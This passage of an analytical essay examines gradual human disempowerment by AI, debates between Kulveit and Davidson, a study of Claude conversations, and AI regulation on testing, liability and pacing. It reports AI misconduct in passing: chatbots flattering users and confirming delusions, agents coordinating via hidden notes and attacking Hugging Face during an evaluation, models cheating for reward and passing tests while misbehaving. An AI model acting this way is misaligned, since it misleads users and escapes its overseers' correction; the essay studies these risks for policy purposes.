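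Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also starts from many smaller harms, but in it they lead to a breakdown. Its "perfect storm" scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringements. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

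Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. People riot, and because they no longer trust official information, governments cannot restore order. Countries busy with their own crises fail to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

This scenario depends on the attack, or some other shock of that size. Without one, the world of 2040 might stay miserable but intact, and might even improve. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires no such shock. Its economy could grow quickly and its public services could work better than today's, while people played a smaller and smaller part in both.

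Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach everywhere within weeks, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, so its figures are not estimates.

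### How much people rely on one AI system

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of national output, major corporate decisions and popular content comes from AI. Individuals' reliance on AI is easier to study because AI companies hold the records. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

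In this study, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered. Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion.

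| What may be distorted | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact | 0.076% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01 to 0.1% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health or society, but in fewer than 1% of those on software, which made up some 40% of all use. Flattery was a more common source of false beliefs than invented facts. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did, and the user built on the answer.

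Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion, not just the potential for it. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying the message did not sound like them. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

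Even a rate this low would affect many people. If the rate were the same on a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. But another Claude model classified the conversations. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, so it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The large differences between subjects are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

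In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people discussed can't fully explain it. It might still reflect a change in who gave ratings, or people becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, except when they regretted what they had done.

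This evidence bears only indirectly on society. Everyone could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, yet have no job and no influence over the government. It is also possible for people to let a chatbot write their messages and still hold elections that change their country's policies. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, which is that people working with AI may outcompete those working without it before AI replaces people outright. If what people produce with AI reflects their values less faithfully, then so will a growing share of what the economy and culture produce. The study did not test whether this is happening.

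### Who would receive the income

The most detailed criticism of the argument is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson agrees that people would stop earning wages. But he argues that people would own the machines by default and their AI systems could invest the money for them, so people would still receive income.

Suppose 100 people produce 10,000 units of income a year. Wages make up 60% of it, as in the United States, and everyone earns the same wage. Ten people own 70% of the capital, another forty own the remaining 30%, and fifty own none. Then AI takes over all the work, output triples, and all the income goes to the owners of capital.

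| | Income each before | Income each after | Group's share before | Group's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten large owners | 340 | 2,100 | 34% | 70% |
| Forty small owners | 90 | 225 | 36% | 30% |
| Fifty people without capital | 60 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

People receive all the income in both cases, as Davidson says, but half of them now receive none. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated and denies only that humanity as a whole would lose it. A tax could undo much of the damage. Taxing everyone's income at 20% and sharing the revenue equally would give each person 60, which is what the poorest half used to earn.

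Davidson also considers AI systems that earn wages themselves. Since anyone with enough computers can run more copies, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their pay. If AI systems earned 60% of the 30,000 units and people took half of that in tax, people would still have 70% of the total.

Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that these protections all depend on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes, so people would rely on it more than before. Davidson asked why reliance would increase, since property already depends entirely on the state. The example suggests that it would increase because people would lose their wages. If the government stopped paying benefits today, the fifty people without capital could still earn 60 each, but after automation their only income would be the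 benefits funded by the 20% tax.

Kulveit also doubted that ordinary investors could reliably own a share of everything in an economy changing so fast. Another participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. That barrier would keep out most AI systems too, so it better explains why some people would fall behind others than why people would fall behind AI.

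A third reply was that income can belong to someone who has no say over it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. Something similar could happen to private owners. If AI managers diverted 1% of people's assets each year to projects of no value to anyone, and the diverted assets grew as fast as the rest, people would own half of the total after 69 years. Owners might put up with this, since many investment funds already charge about 1% a year.

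Davidson would call such managers misaligned, and thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding the power. Kulveit disagrees if "aligned" means only that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, without settling conflicts in some terrible way. It makes little difference to the fifty people without capital whether their influence went to ten other people or to machines, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, because ten people can be voted against, taxed or persuaded.

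### Whether wealth would protect culture

Davidson expects that people who keep their money will also keep control of culture. AI might produce most of it, but people would decide what to pay for. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing instead.

Kulveit answered that this treats people's wishes as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing political debate in the United States, though their owners are vastly poorer than the people they reach. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But the owners might want only the most profitable content. Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that flattery would sell well, at least in the short term.

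A participant in the discussion compared this with the French court before the Revolution, which read Voltaire although his writings undermined it, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI might remove that scarcity. Even if groups that favoured human influence paid for only 1% of AI-made content, they might make it as entertaining as the rest, and people who preferred its message could choose it. This is a reasonable hope for people who already want to keep their influence, but it would help less with people whom the other 99% has persuaded that they don't need any.

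### Could a few leaders agree to stop?

Davidson also objects that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that perhaps dozens of people control them. These people would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, as it does for two patient firms. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would know where events were heading. Davidson doubts that such a group would compete so fiercely that all its members lost power. Handing decisions to AI might also be good for people if the AI were better informed and less selfish than human politicians.

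Davidson asked why leaders who could see this loss of influence coming would not change the AI system's goals. Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large institutions, where the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than directs it. An AI system that works for a government would probably follow the government's institutional interests, and its human leaders might end up approving whatever it proposed. Making it obey one person instead, such as a president, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and citizens and other parts of the state would fight that.

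Kulveit's example was again the British monarchy, which kept its titles after it lost its power. As another participant objected, Parliament did not absorb that power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. This makes the monarchy a weaker model for a loss that nobody notices, but it still shows that a formal position can outlast its power.

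Davidson also tried to build the strongest case for the other side, using a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms that adapt their models, and several rival blocs of countries. People who hand more control to AI gain an advantage over their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the idea that AI deserves to succeed humanity. They come to prefer AI that tells them all is well. Leaders can't easily make binding agreements. To confirm that a country's AI would keep a promise, another country's AI would have to inspect its training data and code, and the first country would refuse for fear that the inspector would pass on its secrets.

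Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still guessed that a future in which everyone loses power despite technically aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson describes this estimate as a rough personal judgement from a few days' work. It gives researchers with limited time a reason to work on the other two dangers first, provided this one will still be manageable later.

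### Whether people can wait and see

Davidson thinks a takeover might be impossible to reverse by the time anyone noticed it, whereas a gradual loss of influence would give people years to study what was happening. They would also have AI to help them and strong reasons to act.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a reason for doubt in a discussion of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. For decades before the financial crisis, banks reduced the cash they kept in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early problems did not lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell too low, then failed all at once. Central banks have since adopted stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a hypothetical crisis. Vredenburgh wants similar tests for the effects of AI on society.

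Wages may be a misleading signal in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. People are especially valuable while a few essential tasks still need them. For the same reason, a strike might remain effective until quite late and then suddenly stop working. A government that waited for wages to fall might have little time left to respond.

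Vredenburgh also points out that caution can fail if officials judge one decision at a time. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, they should avoid any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Each new use of AI may add almost no risk and bring clear benefits, so the principle allows it. But it might forbid the same uses if officials assessed them together, and it doesn't specify which way to assess them.

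Davidson's argument is still strong when warning signs come early and people keep the means to respond. People who have lost some of their influence may find it harder to regain it, so the timing of any resistance matters.

### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster with almost no opposition. Jedlička thinks history makes this implausible. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did so in the 1830s. Industrialisation gave rise to Marxism and to anti-Marxist movements, and the conflicts between them shaped the twentieth century. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data,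 and Hollywood writers demanded limits on its use when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

Jedlička uses *social singularity* for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how AI develops. A forecast of disempowerment could then prove false because people believed it and acted. Countries would also react differently. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb job losses with less unrest than the United States.

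The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, and argue that each may fail or backfire. They also expect countries that hold back to fall behind, so that the most powerful economies might be those whose people have the least influence. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries. But opposition doesn't change the outcome in either account, and neither includes a detailed explanation of why it wouldn't.

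Jedlička's historical examples are less reassuring than the list suggests. The machines stayed in use despite the machine-breakers, who Jedlička acknowledges had little lasting effect. Jedlička also accepts that a government could suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

Simple arithmetic can show when resistance would be enough to offset people's loss of influence. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and lose 5 points a year as AI replaces them, but regain some by resisting. They resist more when they have lost more, but their resistance is more effective when they have more influence left. If *x* is the fraction they still have, suppose resistance restores 30 × *x* × (1 − *x*) points a year.

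| Influence left | Restored in a year | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.7 | −2.3 |
| 79 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| 21 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | −2.3 |

Influence falls from 100 to about 79 and stays there, because resistance by then restores as much as AI removes. If a crisis pushed influence down to 50, it would recover to 79, but below 21 it would keep falling to zero. If replacement removed 8 points a year, resistance would never catch up, because it can restore at most 7.5. The numbers are invented, but they show how Jedlička could be right about some circumstances and Kulveit and colleagues about others. Much depends on how fast AI replaces people and how early people react.

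The strikes and protests against AI so far are some evidence that people react early. They began while most people still had labour and taxes to withhold, which should make resistance more effective. Jedlička concedes that they are too small to halt the spread of AI, but thinks they may grow, especially if they combine with other grievances such as AI-enabled surveillance and censorship. Even a small movement can have large effects if nobody deals with its causes, because its ideas can spread quickly.

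This resistance suggests that the public is not passive, but it may not slow the replacement of people. Rules that protect Hollywood writers don't stop employers in other industries from automating. Strikes and protests held now also can't show whether people could still influence a government that no longer needed their work.

### What stopping one system would change

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, stopping a single AI system would change little. If a company switched off the system that does its accounts, it would buy another. It might not be able to go back to hiring accountants, because fewer people would have trained for the job. No system in the scenario has to misbehave, so an engineer looking for a system to stop might find that each was doing what its owner asked.

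A few systems would matter more than others because a single institution depends on them. If a court ordered a government to withdraw the AI that ran its police force, human officers, who can refuse orders, would have to take over. People would regain an important protection if the court could still enforce its order and the country still had enough trained officers.

Stopping the right system would achieve much more in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where shutting down the AI behind the attack on the power grids could prevent the collapse that year. A different shock could still cause the collapse later, because the grids would be no safer and people would trust each other no more than before. But if governments used the time to repair the grids, the later shock might do much less damage.

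To address the harms in Sharma and colleagues' study, the developer could change one model and reach millions of users. Risky conversations increased at roughly the time two Claude models were released, but too gradually for the releases alone to explain the rise. A less flattering model would probably confirm fewer delusions. Some users would then move to a chatbot that told them what they wanted to hear, and the change would help less if many of them did.

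## What regulation can act on when no single party is the cause

If a law required every developer to make its chatbot less flattering, users who wanted flattery would gain much less by switching. Reducing that gain is the main thing a law can do that a company acting alone cannot, and even laws about single models can do it. The penalty in the two-firm example worked the same way because both firms faced it.

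A regulator still needs something to inspect, which can be a model, the company that develops it, or the pace of the whole industry. The table shows the state of regulation as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Law; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
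| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Outside verification, power to block dangerous models | Introduced in July, since revised |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Resident evaluators, liability, limits on pace | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Ability to shut a model down | Introduced in July |
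| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | A permanent ban | Introduced in September |

### Testing one model at a time

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets special duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke misconduct, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

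The Act uses "systemic" for what one very capable model could do on a large scale, which is slightly misleading because bank regulators use the word for dangers that come from the connections between institutions. The Commission can take some account of a model's surroundings, for example by applying the strict duties to a smaller model because many businesses use it. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers are also asked to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI models. But each developer judges its own model, and nobody has to test the leading models together.

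Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Outside organisations, not the government, would carry out the checks.

Tests of this kind can catch a model that gives competent help with a biological weapon, or one that cheats whenever it can. They also weaken the pressure to hurry, because a careful developer loses less to a hastier rival if the rival's model then fails its test. That depends on the test telling the two models apart, and some retrained models have passed standard tests while still misbehaving on particular prompts. It also depends on having enough staff to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance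 of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses one blueprint for such a requirement, points out that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that the responsible agency could keep up with every release. That agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers models that turn out to be dangerous anyway. Developers would have to be able to shut such a model down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

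A requirement that applies only at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. Even those tests might have come too late, because the agents attacked during an evaluation.

### How spread-out harm gets under the threshold

Regulation would miss other harms because of how lawmakers define the danger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The phrase "materially contribute" is well chosen because it can cover a model even if people or other models contributed too, but "single incident"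 excludes harm that builds up through many smaller events.

Suppose criminals use each of ten models for thousands of small break-ins a year, and the break-ins cost $300 million per model. The total is $3 billion, but no single break-in comes near the $1 billion threshold. Even if a regulator could add up the break-ins for each model, every model would still fall below it. The harm becomes visible only to someone who adds up the losses across models, and no developer has the figures to do that.

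The state laws also refer to a single incident, but a federal discussion draft from June did not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would have solved only part of the problem, because the draft still applied to one model at a time.

Without a high threshold, an official could find grounds to block almost any widely used product, and laws on fraud, medicine and employment already cover many smaller harms. A leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise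 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### Watching the developer

Examining a finished model reveals little about how the company made it. The SAFE AI Act would therefore put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could in principle see faulty training environments, ignored alerts and near misses. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the Act also includes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model, and states could set stricter rules.

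American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. The inspectors see what an occasional visitor would miss, but they can come to share the staff's idea of what is normal, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves them to another plant after at most seven years. An evaluator at OpenAI in June 2026 might have questioned the decision to let the run continue, but might have agreed with it after spending two years watching agents test their limits.

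Some outside scrutiny of AI developers is coming without action by Congress. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to give evaluators from several organisations much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In a letter to the Senate published in September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argues that companies decide how much voluntary access to give, and calls for mandatory independent audits.

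People disagree about who should do the checking. In remarks published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, says he thinks AI moves too fast for fixed rules and prefers competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. The danger is that developers might hire lenient verifiers. Before 2008, the agencies that rated mortgage securities were paid by the banks that sold them, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Making verifiers liable for harm they miss would help, if anybody can trace the harm to them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

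Incident reports are especially useful when harm has many sources, because a regulator can combine them. If ten developers each see one agent leave a note for another, each may dismiss it, but someone reading ten such reports in a month probably would not. From 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it. However, the agents' first notes at OpenAI might not have counted as incidents, because they harmed nobody. According to FPF, the state laws mostly require actual harm, though they include some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

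### Who pays when many contributed

Courts can hold a developer liable even if no regulator foresaw the harm. They have long had to decide who pays when several parties contributed, and they have more than one way to do it.

In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company* (1952), two companies' pipelines leaked into a man's lake and killed his fish. He could not show which company had killed which fish. The Texas Supreme Court let him claim his whole loss from either company and left the two to divide the cost. This rule is called *joint and several liability*. It protects the victim if one contributor is bankrupt or abroad, and it gives each company a reason to care what the others are doing. It can also make a minor contributor pay for everything, so many US states have restricted it.

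In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage. Her mother had taken it while pregnant with her, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

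*Market-share liability* can be fair because each company pays for about as much harm as it probably caused. If DES injured 1,000 people equally badly and one company sold 30% of the pills, that company probably caused about 300 of the injuries. Paying 30% of the damages in all 1,000 cases costs the same as paying in full for 300. This works only because every company's pills were equally dangerous. Many courts have refused to apply the rule to products that differ in how dangerous they are, such as asbestos goods and handguns.

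AI models also differ in how often they cause injuries. Suppose ten developers have equal market shares, each model causes 100 injuries a year, and each developer pays for a tenth of the total. If one improves its model so that it causes only 10, the total falls from 1,000 to 910, and each developer pays for 91 injuries instead of 100. The developer that prevented 90 injuries saves the cost of only nine, the same as each of its rivals. A court could adjust each developer's share for its model's failure rate, but it would need reliable incident reports.

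Market-share liability may also be unnecessary in many AI cases, because companies keep records like the ones METR used to trace messages on the agents' board to their authors. When several known systems together caused one loss, as in the lake case, joint liability fits better.

The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Because every developer would face the same liability, the rule would also work like the penalty in the two-firm example. But it would not cover harm that occurs when every system does what its owner asked. An accountant who loses a job to cheaper software usually has no claim, because competing on price is legal. If a population gradually loses influence over its government, it is hard to say who would sue or for how much.

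### Limiting the pace

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. More than 1,300 people signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, who co-leads a bill written in response. The bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their successors, but would not by itself slow that development.

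OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal in November. Each lab would adopt common limits, based on *perplexity* and other measurements, and commit not to pass one until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain about the next word, or part of a word, as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

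In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

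Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which can have a large effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149. Labs that reached a limit on pretraining would have a strong reason to do more reinforcement learning. This seems the most serious objection, because models learn to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning. A badly chosen limit could slow the models' growth in ability and still make their conduct worse.

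How much a limit would slow progress is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that capability scores rose 52% as fast among published models with the same perplexity as among the best published models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. At that rate, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether this estimate applies to the leading companies, which might also put more effort into whatever the limit did not cover.

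Companies could also cheat on a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that an extremely capable model could simply never use the letter Z. Such a model might predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think the limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways to set the pace.

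The SAFE AI draft is broader. CAISI could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, which could include computing power. Under a limit on computing power, a company would gain less by shifting effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because both need it. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. The bill to ban superintelligence goes furthest and would create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

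### Why rivals cannot simply agree

If every lab would be safer at a slower pace, they could agree to slow down, but competition law makes this risky. US law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay the release of better products could easily violate this rule.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

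Antitrust law is strict for good reason. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution. The government argued that their seemingly public-spirited agreement to share research on the devices let them all avoid a race to install any. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement between AI labs could similarly protect the leading labs from their competitors, or let all of them spend less on safety research.

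Each lab can still set its own limit, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. But if each lab adopts a limit only because the others do, it begins to look like an agreement. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a rule that would restrict competition, and American courts generally protect such requests. *Pacing the Frontier* was addressed to the government. A rule from Congress would bind the labs, including those that refused to sign, without any agreement among them.

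Congress could also permit specific kinds of cooperation. A bill from July would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). The bill concerns threats such as foreign attempts to copy American models, so it would not clearly cover an agreement to slow down.

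### What bank regulators learned

Banking regulators have experience with institutions that each look safe and fail together. Before 2008 they mostly checked banks one at a time. Suppose ten banks each hold assets of 100 and owe 95, and each must keep capital of at least 5% of its assets. Prices fall by 1%, so each bank has assets of 99 and capital of 4. To get back to 5%, it sells assets worth 19 and repays debt. This is prudent for one bank, but if all ten sell at once and push prices down by another 1%, each is left with assets of 79.2 and capital of 3.2. Each is then below 5% again and has to sell another 15.2.

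After the crisis, regulators added rules for the system as a whole. Under the international standards called Basel III, they can make all banks build up extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, then lift that requirement in a downturn so that banks don't have to sell assets to meet it. Banks whose failure would do the most damage to others must hold more capital at all times.

AI regulators could copy parts of this without having to identify everything that could go wrong. They could set stricter requirements for a model when many hospitals, banks or government offices depend on it, as the Commission already can to some extent. They could also adapt the banks' stress tests by running agents from several companies in one simulated market or network and looking for failures that appear only when the agents run together.

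The comparison fails on measurement. Bank losses are in money, so a regulator can add them up and work out how much capital would absorb them. There is no common unit for adding a cheating agent to a mistaken diagnosis, and nothing quite like capital to set aside against them. Bank regulators also know roughly who owes what to whom, and have centuries of crises to learn from. Timing is also a problem, because banks normally get up to a year to build the extra capital, whereas the agents at OpenAI replaced their message board within days. Finally, a central bank can lend to a bank that runs short, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

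Watching the whole system has not made banking safe either. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, was small enough to escape the strictest American rules. When it failed in March 2023, the authorities decided that it did threaten the system and protected all its depositors. A list of the most important AI models could similarly leave out one that turns out to threaten the whole system.

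### The case against rules for the whole industry

A regulator who limits "the rate of growth in capabilities" has to decide what counts as growth. If the measure is precise, such as perplexity, companies know whether they comply but can work around it. A broader measure is harder to work around, but it gives officials more discretion, and companies can't easily tell in advance what is legal. Better measurement would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Using several measures at once seems the best available response, and neither Pachocki nor Kaplan proposes relying on perplexity alone.

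Whoever sets the pace of AI development would also gain a lot of power. Officials who decided when each lab could take its next step would influence which lab led, so every lab would have a reason to court them. A government could hold back civilian AI while its own agencies used stronger systems. Large companies might welcome expensive rules that kept out smaller competitors. Altman and Brockman themselves say that one benefit of competition is preventing a concentration of power.

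Supporters can answer that the power is already concentrated. A few chief executives now decide how fast to develop AI, and outsiders cannot appeal their decisions. Courts can overrule an agency, and voters can replace the government that runs it. This answer is good where courts and elections work, and it is a reason to write the controls into law. Congress could make limits expire unless it renewed them, and keep the people who measure capabilities separate from those who decide how to respond. All three main bills would also leave stronger state laws in place, so one captured federal agency could not remove every protection.

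A national limit in the United States would not bind a developer in China, which is why *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort. A limit that slowed only the more careful countries might do little for safety.

### Does blaming the process excuse the people in it?

If competition forced every company to act as it did, it can seem that nobody did anything wrong. An executive who cut a safety check can say that rivals would have cut it anyway, and ask for a law instead of accepting blame.

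AI companies have an interest in blaming competition. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious labs will fall behind. It also says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The cost was presumably real, but the pause shows that one company could stop by itself. Competition can make a careful choice harder, but people are usually still responsible for what they choose when the careful choice was possible.

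Critics of structural explanations could find much to cite in the financial crisis. An official American inquiry concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable and that leaders in finance and government had ignored warnings, yet hardly any senior bankers went to prison. One reason was that responsibility inside large banks was so divided that prosecutors struggled to prove what any one person had known.

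Britain changed that structure in 2016, when it began requiring banks to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each major part of the business. If something goes wrong there, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, relying heavily on outside suppliers, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the main supplier was ready. The second fine was small, and the manager did not cause the whole failure, but regulators could still identify someone who should have checked, even with many suppliers involved.

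An AI law could likewise require each developer to name the person who decides whether a suspicious run continues. On 27 June 2026, that person would have had a strong reason to ask what the agents were using the store for. But the method is fair only where the named person could have changed the outcome. It would suit a run that somebody left going, but it would be much harder to justify for the pace of an industry or the slow replacement of accountants.

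## Whether alignment research should turn from single systems to groups

A legislature can require AI companies to test their agents together, or to prove that they are keeping an agreement, only if somebody knows how to do it. Critch argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that preparing such methods is the most important thing a computer scientist can do to keep AI from causing human extinction. Companies may be right to tell lawmakers that a demand is impossible if the method is still ten years of research away, but that claim is harder to make once the method exists.

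Critch also argued that most alignment research, which concerns one person and one AI system, is inadequate for this purpose. Other researchers think work on single systems still does the most good. They mainly disagree about where one more researcher or grant would make the largest difference.

### The case for moving

Critch's central argument is that a company has reason to pay for research on AI obedience whatever others do, because it will lose customers if its AI agents ignore instructions. It has much less reason to pay for research on how all companies could slow down together. He concludes that an additional researcher would do more good working on bargaining, cooperation and joint governance. He wrote in 2021 that he would change his mind if the trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

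AI companies are still trying to align single systems but have not succeeded. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want obedient agents in 2026, yet it had to halt training twice because of what its agents had done. Companies also have the most reason to fix faults that customers notice. Faults that appear only under rare conditions lose them few sales, so companies may neglect some of the most important alignment work.

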